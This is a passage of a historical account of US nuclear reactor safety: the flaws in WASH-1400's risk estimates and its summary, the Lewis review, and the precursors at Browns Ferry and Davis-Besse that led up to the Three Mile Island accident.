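The Reactor Safety Study found that core melts were more likely than officials had thought, but expected most of them to do little harm outside the plant. In the pressurised-water reactor, molten fuel would usually go through the concrete floor, and the soil would trap much of the radioactivity. This "China syndrome" had alarmed the safeguards committee in 1966, but the study rated it much less harmful than a burst containment. Using 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather records and census data, the study estimated that one core melt in 170 would kill more than ten people within about a year, and that such an accident would happen about once in three million reactor-years. On this measure, the AEC's figure of one in a million was not too optimistic. The report contained findings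 unwelcome to both the industry and its opponents.

### The summary that people read

Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers, an idea that came from Ramey. Its charts showed 100 nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely than other accidents and natural disasters to cause large numbers of deaths. The summary put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion. It rated a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people about as likely as a meteor strike that did the same.

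Airline crashes happen often enough to count, while the study's figures for reactor accidents came from multiplying estimates, many of them uncertain. The summary gave error ranges in the notes to its charts, including a factor of five either way for the probabilities, but the same team had also estimated those ranges.

The charts also left out most of the deaths. They counted only people who would die soon after an accident, because the team had no comparable figures for the delayed effects of other disasters. For the worst accident in the study, the charts showed 3,300 deaths, but the main report also estimated 1,500 cancer deaths a year for about 30 years, or roughly 45,000. The summary did mention cancer, but it gave the yearly deaths from a smaller accident, 170, next to the 17,000 cancer deaths a year expected anyway among the people exposed. Averaged over all accidents, the main report's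 figures imply several hundred cancer deaths for every early death. If the study's probabilities were right, the risk would still be small, at about two deaths a year from 100 reactors, but the charts gave readers little idea that most of those deaths would be from cancer.

On releasing the study, the NRC called it "a soundly based and impressive work". Critics attacked its calculations and its summary. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that Congressman Morris Udall held hearings in March 1977 and told the NRC of a "widespread belief" that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. Udall wanted an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC offered a technical review instead, and appointed seven people under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some had criticised the study and others had defended it.

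### What the Lewis group found

After a year-long review, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (September 1978) that event trees and fault trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more. They called WASH-1400 the most complete single picture of accident probabilities then available. They rejected the argument that the method was fundamentally flawed, since the trees only put ordinary logic into practice.

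The reviewers were much more critical of the numbers. They said the error ranges were "greatly understated" because the team had too little data, could not measure common-cause failures and had used some doubtful statistics. They could not say how much wider the ranges should be, or even whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which would make the real risk higher. But it had also used many of the regulators' cautious assumptions and given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which would make the real risk lower.

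The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned how the study team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods in the boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," they wrote. One rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts, and the team took this as its lower limit. For the upper limit, it assumed that whenever one rod failed there was a 1 per cent chance that they all would, which gives one in a million. It then multiplied the two limits and took the square root to get one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same limits gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher.

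The reviewers preferred an estimate that NRC staff had made from experience. In 659 reactor-years, testing had found one shutdown system, at a reactor in Germany, that would not have worked. If such a fault went unnoticed for two weeks on average, the system would fail about six times in 100,000 demands, which was four or five times the study's estimate. The staff's estimate rested on a single event, but that event had actually happened. Part of the NRC's staff had long defended the control-rod calculation, and the reviewers thought this defensiveness was at worst a "siege mentality".

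They also thought the team had dismissed some causes of accidents too easily, including earthquakes and fires. The team assumed that an earthquake would melt the core only if two safety systems failed together. In an earthquake of the size the plant had to survive, each system had a one in 1,000 chance of damage. The chance of losing both would be one in a million if the damage was independent, or one in 1,000 if damage to one always meant damage to the other. The team again took the same kind of midpoint, and ended with about one earthquake-caused core melt in ten million reactor-years. Yet when it checked the plants against their earthquake requirements, it had found their design deficient in some areas. For fires, it first relied on judgement. After a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, it estimated that fires might add about 20 per cent to the core-melt rate, and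 still considered them a minor risk. The main report covers hurricanes and tidal waves in a single short paragraph, which calls the risk negligible and gives no figure.

Fires also fit badly into the diagrams. Branches for "fire" and "no fire" cannot distinguish a fire that someone puts out in a minute from one that burns for hours. Similarly, branches for "open" and "shut" leave out a valve that leaks.

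The reviewers considered it impossible in principle to show that a set of trees includes every accident. Rasmussen's team had admitted that it could not prove its list was complete, but thought it had probably not missed anything that would change the overall risk. The reviewers accepted that an analyst could give reasonable assurance that the omissions were small, but said that any such result would remain open to revision. They also objected that the team had not widened its error ranges when it applied its results for two reactors to 98 others. Peach Bottom, one of the two, had an automatic pump trip that cut its estimated risk from one kind of accident by a factor of ten. Many other reactors did not have it in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978.

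Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, was later much more favourable to the study. In a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, he said that after 40 years the study had still captured every important accident sequence, and that its frequencies were "more or less right". This may be fair for failures that begin inside a running plant. It seems too generous for earthquakes and floods, which the team had examined much less closely. The study also considered only reactors running at full power.

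### A footnote and a reply

Frank von Hippel of Princeton University signed the review but added a footnote to its summary. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to give "a high level of confidence" that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial operation with the largest reactors. By the same reasoning as the Planning Research Corporation's estimate in the 1960s, that record without a core melt shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one in 100 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team also counted military reactors, which gave it almost 2,000 reactor-years and a limit that it put at one in 1,000. Its estimate of one in 20,000 was 20 times lower than that limit. Only the trees supported a rate that low, and von Hippel was not willing to trust them that much.

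The Electric Power Research Institute, which did research for the utilities, thought instead that the estimate was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* presents its case that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. But the same analysis found the study's error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, so the industry's defence of the study supported the main statistical complaint against it. This finding also makes the precise factor of 12 hard to take seriously, since the analysts' own calculation could contain just as much unrecognised uncertainty.

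### The ranking that changed little

For plant safety, the review's most important finding was that the NRC had not adjusted its research and regulatory priorities enough to reflect the study's results. Three years before Lewis and colleagues reported this, the study had identified transients, small loss-of-coolant accidents and human error as important parts of the risk. The check valves were an exception, since that weakness had already been dealt with at the affected reactors. They were a specific fault with a cheap remedy, much like the reactor vessels that the safeguards committee had worried about in 1965. Small leaks and operators' mistakes were a wider problem, and dealing with them would have meant changing what the agency studied and how it regulated.

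The main report of the Reactor Safety Study gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a reason not to hurry. It anticipated that some readers would want to redesign reactors to remove the largest contributors to risk, but argued that if the risks were as small as the study found, such changes "may not be necessary, and could potentially be self defeating". It also described the further research it suggested as not urgent. This reassurance was arguably the study's worst mistake, an error of judgement more than arithmetic. It depended on the overall probability, the least reliable number in the report, and weakened the case for acting on the list of accidents, the most useful part.

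### January 1979

The NRC's commissioners accepted the review. On 18 January 1979 their chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The commissioners no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, and they agreed that its peer review had been inadequate. In the same statement, they supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

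Under their instructions, the staff could use the method to compare the importance of different accidents or one design with another. They could not use it to estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail unless they had enough data and could either measure the uncertainty or show that the estimate was cautious. No regulatory decision could rest mainly on the study's probabilities, and the staff had to look for past decisions that had relied on them.

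The distinction did not come across well. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", and many inside the agency seem to have understood the decision the same way. Tom Murley, who had helped Rasmussen start the study and later ran the NRC's office of reactor regulation, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". The remark appears in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history by Wellock.

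The commissioners had good reason to separate the two uses. An engineer can show that an accident path exists just by tracing it through the plant, and a colleague can check the work against the drawings or test the valve. To estimate how often cores will melt, analysts need every important path, a good failure rate for each part and the right allowance for failures with a shared cause. They need less to rank the causes of core melts. If all the study's estimates were ten times too low, the smallest pipe breaks would still cause nearly seven times as many core melts as the largest.

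A ranking can still be wrong if some estimates are further off than others. The team thought its figure for the largest breaks could be off by a factor of about ten, and its figure for the smallest by a factor of about three. If the rate for the largest breaks were at the top of its range and the rate for the smallest at the bottom, the largest would cause 30 core melts in a million reactor-years and the smallest about seven, which reverses the order. Small breaks would still be a serious danger, because even that low figure is more than twice the team's central estimate for the largest breaks, which the AEC had spent years preparing for. An engineer who accepted every criticism in the Lewis review would still have had good reason to work on small leaks, and the January instructions allowed it.

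## Two near misses: Browns Ferry in 1975 and Davis-Besse in 1977

By January 1979 the NRC could use real events as well as event trees to understand how a plant could fail. Two American plants had gone through some of the steps of a serious accident without harming the public. Engineers call such an event a precursor, or a near miss.

Precursors are useful because most chains of failures stop partway. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-100 chance, the first two will occur together about 100 times as often as all three. Lewis and colleagues used a similar example to argue that a regulator can learn a great deal before an accident happens. A shared cause gives far less warning because it can produce all three failures at once.

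### A candle under the control room

The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. On 22 March 1975 its first two reactors, both boiling-water types, were running at full power. The cable spreading room was directly below their control room. Lochbaum explains in *Fire at the Nuclear Plant* (2015) that the wires from the control panels came down through the control room floor into this room and fanned out to equipment all over the plant.

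Workers had opened a seal in one wall of this room to run extra cables and were resealing it. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the cable-room side, so air would flow out through any gap. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), they checked a temporary seal for leaks with a candle, whose flame would flicker in a draught. The seal was made of polyurethane, which Touran's *The Browns Ferry Fire* (2022) describes as highly flammable. The seal caught fire, and the fire spread along the cables into the reactor building.

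The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* reports that the fire started at about 12:20 and that some 20 minutes later the controls and instruments for Unit 1's emergency cooling began to behave oddly. An operator shut the reactor down at 12:51. Within about ten minutes the plant had lost power to equipment that cooled the reactor, and the valves on the main steam lines had closed. Steam could no longer reach the condenser, and the steam-driven pumps that normally fed the reactor stopped. Lochbaum writes that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's, though Unit 2 always had enough water.

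Unit 1 still had some ordinary pumps, but they could push water into the reactor only if the pressure inside was below about 350 pounds per square inch, and it was far higher. At 1:20 the operators opened relief valves by remote control, letting steam out into a large pool of water inside the containment. The pressure fell and the pumps began to add water to the reactor. The water level in the reactor, normally about 5 metres above the fuel, had fallen to a little over 1 metre above it.

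At about six in the evening the last working relief valves closed by themselves. The pressure rose again, leaving the operators with a small pump meant for moving the control rods, which could not have kept up for long. By the decay-heat formula, the core was still producing about 0.7 per cent of full power, or more than 20 megawatts. The crew got the valves working again at 9:50, and normal shutdown cooling resumed the next morning. Repairing the cables took a year and a half.

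Browns Ferry had plenty of backups, with separate pumps and power supplies. But even a pump with its own room and motor depends on the wires that carry its start signal, and many of those wires ran close together. Rules on cable separation were supposed to stop a fire in one cable tray from disabling both a system and its backup, but Lewis and colleagues found that the plant had broken them. They saw a wider problem, since a safety analyst works from the design and has to trust that the builders followed it. The last four relief valves also shared a weakness, because they all relied on compressed air from a single tank, which had run out.

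### One chance in 300

The August 1974 draft of WASH-1400 gave no figure for large electrical fires. Rasmussen's team reasoned that a fire was unlikely to start near the cable room, that firefighters would limit it, and that even if they failed, features such as cable separation would make a large release unlikely. After the Browns Ferry fire, the Environmental Protection Agency asked for a thorough study of similar failures, and the team replied with a calculation in the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975).

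It took the fire as given and looked at the period when the relief valves had failed or could have. For the core to melt then, the crew would have had to fail in four ways, each within about two hours:

- The relief valves fail and nobody repairs one in time: 0.06.
- Nobody restores a cooling pump driven by steam: 0.4.
- Nobody opens a bypass that would roughly double the flow from the control-rod pump: 0.3.
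- Nobody restores the standby pumps meant for injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid: 0.4.

Multiplying these gives 0.003, about one chance in 300. American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years and had one such fire, so the team multiplied this figure by one in 200 and got roughly one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years. Its statement that fires might add about 20 per cent to the risk comes from this estimate.

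The result depended heavily on estimated repair times. When the team made several of these estimates 50 per cent longer, the figure rose to five core melts in 100,000 reactor-years, as many as from all the study's other causes combined. The multiplication also treated the repairs as independent, although smoke from one fire could have delayed several of them.

Lewis and colleagues objected that the team had treated some events with definite causes as random. The last relief valves failed after five and a half hours, and the team fitted a formula for random failures to that time, which implied a 63 per cent chance that they would have failed sooner. But the valves depended on a tank of air, which does not empty at random. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 on the next. They declined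 to say whether the estimate of one in 300 was too high or too low, and thought people had spent too much effort arguing over whether the fire was a near miss.

This is a good criticism of the arithmetic, but it does not make the fire less alarming. The reviewers themselves called it the most serious accident yet at an American water-cooled commercial reactor. They thought people had saved the reactor by improvising, despite mistakes such as not using water on the fire early on, and a regulator cannot require that kind of skill.

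The NRC reacted quickly at first. It told plants to check their seals, the seal materials and how they controlled flames, and to report within 20 days. In February 1976 a review group led by Stephen Hanauer, who had earlier reviewed emergency cooling for the AEC, published its advice in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976). New fire guidelines followed, but the binding rule, known as Appendix R, came only in 1980. It required each plant to protect one set of equipment needed for safe shutdown, for example with a wall that could withstand fire for three hours. Connecticut Light and Power challenged the rule in court and lost.

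### A stuck valve at 9 per cent power

The second near miss burned nothing and looked much less serious. Davis-Besse, near Toledo in Ohio, was a new pressurised-water plant with a reactor from Babcock and Wilcox, the company that had also supplied Three Mile Island. On 24 September 1977 it was running at 9 per cent power, with its turbine disconnected. Babcock and Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to find out what had happened. Kelly's sworn account is in the *Transcript of Proceedings* (1979) of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. With some figures from NRC files, it gives this sequence:

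1. A false signal shut a valve that fed water to one of the steam generators. As that generator boiled down, the control system shut more valves, and the plant lost its whole supply of feedwater.
2. Less heat was now leaving the reactor's cooling circuit, so the pressure there rose. The relief valve opened to let off steam, and an operator shut the reactor down.
3. The pressure fell, but the relief valve stayed open, because a relay was missing from its control circuit. The plant was now having a small-break loss-of-coolant accident.
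4. At 1,600 pounds per square inch, high-pressure injection started automatically. This is the part of emergency core cooling that deals with small leaks.
5. The water-level reading went up while the pressure was still going down, and the operators cut the injection.
6. After about 20 minutes, with the pressure down from 2,255 to 875 pounds, they realised that the relief valve was open. They closed the block valve, a second valve in the same line.
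7. About half an hour later the level reading dropped sharply. They restarted the injection and brought the plant under control.

The level reading came from the pressuriser, a tall tank connected to the cooling circuit by a pipe. It holds water with a cushion of steam above it, which keeps the circuit under pressure. Normally the circuit contains no other steam. If water leaks from a pipe, the level in the tank falls, so operators used the level to judge how full the whole circuit was.

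The relief valve is at the top of this tank, in the steam. When it stuck open, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch, which lowered the boiling point of water from about 650 degrees Fahrenheit to about 530. Steam bubbles formed in the pipes. Because steam takes up much more room than water, the bubbles pushed water into the pressuriser, towards the opening. Similarly, fizzy drink rises in a shaken bottle when someone opens it, although the amount of drink hasn't increased. The gauge at Davis-Besse correctly showed a high level in the tank, but the reactor was losing water. After the operators closed the block valve, the bubbles collapsed and water ran back out of the tank, which explains the later drop in level.

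Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that five licensed operators took part in the decision to cut the injection or went along with it. Babcock and Wilcox's instructors had drilled them never to let the pumps fill the pressuriser completely, because without a cushion of steam in it, even slight warming of the water can make the circuit's pressure jump. An operator who broke this rule on the company's simulator would fail the certification exam. The training was sound for a leak from a water pipe, but for a leak from the top of the pressuriser, it led operators to turn off the water they needed. Derivan has an interest in blaming the training, but the company's own correspondence supports his account.

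Two things prevented damage. First, the reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power, so there was little decay heat. Twenty minutes after shutdown, a core that has run for a year gives off about 1.4 per cent of its earlier power, which in this case would be about 0.13 per cent of full power. The real figure was lower because the fuel was nearly new. Second, the operators stopped the leak after 20 minutes, whereas the leak at Three Mile Island in 1979 went on for more than two hours.

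### Four warnings

Back at the company's offices in Virginia, Kelly described the event to a room of about 30 people. Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency core cooling, told him afterwards that cutting the injection could have damaged the core in other circumstances. A month later Davis-Besse had another event involving the injection pumps. Kelly asked the simulator instructors about it. They said they taught operators to check pressure and temperature as well as level before stopping the pumps, and could not understand why the crew had done otherwise.

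Kelly wanted the written instructions to agree with this, and on 1 November 1977 sent a memo to seven people, including Dunn and the managers of safety analysis and training. In it, Kelly proposed guidelines for customers and asked for "thoughts". None of the seven offered any, and Kelly did not follow up with them. Kelly had sent an ordinary memo instead of using the company's formal system for raising "preliminary safety concerns".

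Frank Walters, who worked in the department that dealt with customers and was not on Kelly's list, replied on 10 November. According to Derivan, who later found the full text, Walters had consulted the training department and thought the operators had responded correctly, given their training. He repeated the assumption that had misled them, that pressure and water level would move in the same direction in a loss-of-coolant accident, and was sarcastic about filling the circuit every time the injection came on. Kelly may have made this mistake more likely, because, as Derivan points out, Kelly had not explained in the memo that the level had behaved in a way nobody expected.

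Dunn was much more direct in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978), a memo of 9 February to Jim Taylor, the manager of licensing, with copies to ten others. Dunn warned that had the reactor been at full power, with fuel that had been in use for longer, an uncovered core and possible fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". He proposed that operators keep injecting until the pressure was back to normal and the water no hotter than normal, so that it could not be boiling, or until the larger low-pressure pumps had taken over steadily for ten minutes. Dunn wrote to Taylor again, but Walters's department worried that following this rule would fill the circuit completely. Its manager, Don Hallman, raised the concern with Bruce Karrasch, who ran Kelly's unit. The question was still unsettled in March 1979, and no customer had heard of Dunn's rule.

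Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at TVA, found the same problem by analyzing small leaks in Babcock and Wilcox reactors. He asked how operators would respond if the pressurizer's water level rose while the pressure fell. Babcock and Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to answer, and did not pass his concern on to other utilities. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had also received the analysis, and that neither had alerted the plants.

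The NRC already had its own warning. In January 1978 Thomas Novak, an NRC official, signed a note telling the design reviewers in his branch that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake, but the agency did not tell the utilities. The NRC had also looked into the Davis-Besse incident, but the plant's first notice was little help. In it, Jack Evans, the station superintendent, reported that the injection "was maintained" in operation, which left out the step that worried Dunn.

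Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock and Wilcox plants nine times before the 1979 accident, presumably including this one. The company's nine reactors had run for roughly 30 reactor-years by then, so a valve had stuck open about once every three or four reactor-years. WASH-1400 had estimated that the smallest pipe breaks, which drain a reactor in a similar way, would happen once in 1,000 reactor-years. Some of the nine failures may have been brief, but the company could hardly have thought the fault rare. It did not tell its customers about the failures, and its training did not stress that a stuck-open valve was a loss-of-coolant accident. From January 1978, a federal rule required suppliers to report serious defects to the NRC. Late in 1979 the agency investigated whether the company had broken that rule, in a case Ward and Wilber titled *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10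 CFR Part 21*.

### The four questions at each plant

| | Browns Ferry, before the fire | Davis-Besse, before September 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone describe the failure mode? | Yes. The cable rules existed to prevent it. | Partly. WASH-1400 covered small leaks, but Babcock and Wilcox did not expect the level to rise. |
| Did those responsible judge it likely enough to matter? | Enough to require separation, though Rasmussen's team gave fires no figure. | No. Reviewers concentrated on the largest pipe breaks. |
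| Did it change designs or rules? | Yes, but the plant did not fully comply. | No. |
| Did the people running the plant know? | The workers with the candle evidently did not appreciate the danger. | No. |

The two incidents differed most in what followed. Browns Ferry led to inspections and eventually to a binding rule. After Davis-Besse, people at a manufacturer, a utility and the NRC understood the failure and described it in writing, but the only practical result seems to have been a small change in emergency procedures. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes the change as an instruction to rule out a leak, such as one from a stuck valve, before stopping the pumps.

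One reason may be that the Browns Ferry fire closed a large plant for 18 months and was hard to ignore, while the Davis-Besse incident caused no damage. The remedies also differed. Fire safety mostly meant walls, seals and cables, which the NRC was used to regulating. Dunn was asking operators to do the opposite of what their examiners had taught them. This cost almost nothing in equipment, but it required several departments to admit that the training was wrong.

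### How many other memos were there?

These warnings are famous because the same sequence happened again. Anyone who searches a company's files after an accident will probably find a memo that predicted it, and will not see the hundreds that predicted events that never happened. When Walters and Hallman read these warnings, they had no way of knowing whether they would come true.

The surviving papers give this objection some support. An NRC digest of plant events listed Davis-Besse under "valve malfunctions", just after an entry about a replaced relay. *Notification of Licensing Boards* (Moseley, 1979) mentions six concerns about Babcock and Wilcox plants that NRC staff had raised on 28 February 1979, after only a preliminary evaluation. Nobody seems to have counted the comparable memos inside the company. The best available estimate comes from formal reports. Analysts at Oak Ridge later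 reviewed about 19,400 reports that plants had filed between 1969 and 1979 and identified 169 events as precursors, which is one per 115 reports, or about 15 a year for the whole industry.

A small office could have studied 15 events a year and written to every plant about each one. Finding those 15 among some 1,800 reports would have been harder, and the analysts at Oak Ridge had the advantage of knowing about Three Mile Island. Still, Dunn's memo was unusually detailed. It described a real event, explained the danger and gave a remedy in two sentences. People in three organisations also raised the concern within about eight months, though they may have influenced one another. The difficulty of spotting the warning beforehand is a good reason not to judge Walters harshly, but it is a weaker defence of the NRC, which had had a ranking of accidents since 1975. Anyone who had sorted the incoming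 reports by that ranking would have put a small leak made worse by operators near the top.

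## Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, 13 months after Dunn's memo, a small leak that operators made worse destroyed the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor had first sustained a chain reaction exactly a year earlier. Twelve days before the accident, *The China Syndrome* had opened in American cinemas, a thriller in which a physicist warns that a melted core could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Walker, who grew up about 20 miles from the plant, considers the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

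### The first 139 minutes

The plant was running at 97 per cent power. According to the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the first of the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at 36 seconds past four in the morning. Two seconds later, the turbine had also shut down. Rosztoczy (2019), in *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident*, traces the stoppage to operators who were cleaning equipment that purifies the turbine's water. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, recounts that feedwater problems had already shut down the reactor 12 times, including three times on a single day in December 1978.

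As at Davis-Besse, the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose and the relief valve opened. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. When the pressure fell, the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

A second fault kept the emergency pumps from refilling the steam generators. The pumps had started automatically, but workers had shut two valves for a test a few days earlier and forgotten to reopen them. Tags hanging from other switches covered the lights that would have shown the valves were shut, and the operators took eight minutes to find and open them. Rosztoczy raises the possibility that the delay also helped to jam the relief valve, since the extra heat may have forced water through it as well as steam.

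High-pressure injection came on automatically at about 1,000 gallons a minute. Then the water level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, as had happened at Davis-Besse. The operators, trained never to let that tank fill, cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. They also deliberately drained more than 100 gallons a minute from the circuit. Lochbaum puts the leak through the valve at 700 gallons a minute, while the Rogovin report, from an inquiry that the NRC commissioned under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, puts it at 220. By either estimate, the operators' cut took the injection rate from above the leak rate to below it.

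More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some of the most important instruments were on the back of the control panel. Even so, the crew had plenty of evidence of a leak, but they explained most of it away one reading at a time.

| Minutes after the start | What the plant showed | What the crew made of it |
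|---|---|---|
| 25, 40 and 80 | The pipe below the relief valve was abnormally hot | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening |
| 32 | Water leaving the core was above 700 degrees Fahrenheit, the top of the scale | Broken sensors |
| 38 | Pumps had been clearing water from the containment floor for nearly half an hour | They switched the pumps off without asking where the water came from |
| 39 | Neutron readings outside the reactor vessel were climbing | They had no explanation |
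| 45 to 85 | Radiation in water drained from the circuit rose tenfold | An oversensitive instrument |
| 73 to 101 | The main coolant pumps drew erratic current and then shook violently | They switched the pumps off to save them |

The neutron readings rose because water normally blocks many neutrons before they reach the detectors, and the amount of water was falling. The loss of water also caused the shaking, because the pumps were now pushing a mixture of steam and water. That mixture kept cooling the fuel until the last two pumps stopped, at 101 minutes. The steam and water then separated, and the water level sank below the top of the core.

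The core was then producing a little under 1 per cent of its earlier power, or about 25 megawatts, according to the decay-heat formula. Removing that much heat as steam takes roughly 150 gallons of cold water a minute, more than the crew was letting in. The crew at Davis-Besse had faced about a tenth as much heat.

At 139 minutes an operator arriving for the day shift closed the block valve and stopped the leak.

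### Sixteen hours to a working pump

The reactor remained short of water after the valve was closed because injection was off or too low for long stretches of that day. The managers and engineers who had arrived to help were also slow to understand that the core was damaged. In the hottest fuel, the zirconium cladding reacted with steam and produced between 1,000 and 1,300 pounds of hydrogen. Some of it reached the containment, where it burned at about 1.50 that afternoon and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch. In the evening, some 16 hours after the accident began, the crew restarted one of the main coolant pumps and restored a steady flow through the core. Removing the steam and gas still trapped in the circuit took days longer.

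The worst alarm outside the plant came later. On Friday 30 March, after NRC officials misinterpreted a burst of radiation, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, other NRC officials mistakenly feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel was about to explode. Hydrogen had burned on Wednesday, but in a different part of the plant.

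President Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate the accident. Its official name was the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, but it is usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It took more than 150 depositions and reported in October 1979.

### What was left of the core

The Kemeny Commission had to estimate the damage to the core without being able to inspect it. It estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods and that the upper 30 to 40 per cent of the core might have passed 4,000 degrees Fahrenheit. It cited an NRC study that put the amount of melted fuel between zero and a few tons, and an Argonne National Laboratory analysis that found such melting unlikely. It saw no indication that any material hot enough to melt steel had touched the reactor vessel.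 The Rogovin report, published in January 1980, estimated that much of the fuel would have begun to melt if the block valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes.

Part of the core had melted anyway. When engineers lowered a camera into the reactor vessel in 1982, they found a cavity where the top of the core had been. Later work showed that about half of the core had melted, perhaps ten times the upper end of the NRC's range. About 20 tons of it had run down like lava, in Lochbaum's comparison, and pooled in the bottom of the vessel.

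Two well-staffed inquiries had badly underestimated the damage. Several instruments had gone off scale during the accident because they were not designed to track one, and much of the surviving record came from a recorder that Babcock and Wilcox had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed. The accident had come closer than anyone knew to the one the safeguards committee had worried about in 1966, in which molten fuel would breach the vessel. But the vessel held 20 tons of molten material without failing, which is better than most people would have predicted.

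### The barriers that worked

Three Mile Island supplies two examples of equipment that engineers added because of an analysis and that later worked in an emergency.

The containment helped keep almost all of the radioactive iodine inside the plant. Between 13 and 17 curies escaped in the month after the accident, less than one millionth of the total. About 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling circuit, 10.6 million in water on the containment floor and 4 million in tanks in the building next door. The Kemeny Commission found no detectable release of long-lived caesium and strontium, although the fuel had lost a lot of both. Between 2.4 million and 13 million curies of gases such as xenon and krypton did escape, but these hardly react with other substances and disperse quickly.

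The containment building was only part of the reason so little iodine and caesium escaped. Devanney points out in *TMI Lessons* that the NRC's models had predicted the release of a sizeable share of both, but nearly all of it stayed on surfaces and in water inside the plant. The commission's figures support part of this. On 1 April the containment air held only about 36,000 curies of iodine, a small fraction of what was in the water, because chemistry had kept most of the iodine out of the air. Still, 36,000 curies is more than 2,000 times what escaped, and without a sealed building much of it could have blown towards Harrisburg.

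The containment building was not completely sealed either. The iodine in the neighbouring tanks had left it through ordinary pipework, much of it while the plant was draining water from the cooling circuit. Filters in the adjacent building then performed poorly because part of their charcoal was already spent. The NRC had waived the tests for one set of filters and had never required any for the other.

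The commission estimated that the radiation would cause 0.7 cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. An average of 0.7 means roughly a 50 per cent chance of no deaths, 35 per cent of one and 12 per cent of two. The main harm to health was severe but short-lived mental stress. The commission also calculated that in a complete meltdown, the containment and the bedrock below it would probably have held most of the radioactivity. It warned that it had not considered further mistakes by the operators, or weak points where pipes and cables pass through the containment walls.

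The second example is emergency cooling, which the AEC had required with the largest pipe break in mind. At Three Mile Island it started automatically, and the commission concluded that it would have prevented the damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left it alone. The AEC had got utilities to buy the right equipment but had done much less to make sure that operators knew when to leave it running.

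### The accident that nobody had calculated

Rosztoczy gives the clearest account of how licensing missed this accident. Before joining the NRC, he had managed safety analysis at Combustion Engineering, another reactor manufacturer, so he is describing his own profession's mistake. Federal rules already required manufacturers to analyse every size of break, from the largest pipe down to a leak that the plant's normal water supply could offset, but their calculations stopped at about 0.1 square feet. The relief valve's opening was about 2 square inches, roughly a seventh of that size.

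They stopped there partly because calculations for small leaks were slow and expensive on the computers of the day. They also assumed that even smaller breaks would be less dangerous, because from one of the larger breaks downwards, each smaller break had milder consequences than the last. Analysis after the accident showed that this trend reverses for very small breaks, which are more dangerous the smaller they are.

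They had also assumed that the position of a small hole made no difference, but the incident at Davis-Besse had shown that it mattered when the hole was at the top of the pressuriser. In Babcock and Wilcox's plants, a dip in the pipe between the pressuriser and the rest of the circuit also trapped water and blocked steam, which kept the water-level reading high while the core emptied.

The relief valve got little attention because its designers did not class it as safety equipment. They reasoned that if it stuck open, an operator could close the block valve. But the operator would have to know that the relief valve was open, and nothing in the control room showed its position directly. If the designers had classed the relief valve as safety equipment, they would have had to test it under accident conditions, and Rosztoczy thinks it would probably have failed. The manufacturer had not been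 told that the valve must be able to close after water had passed through it.

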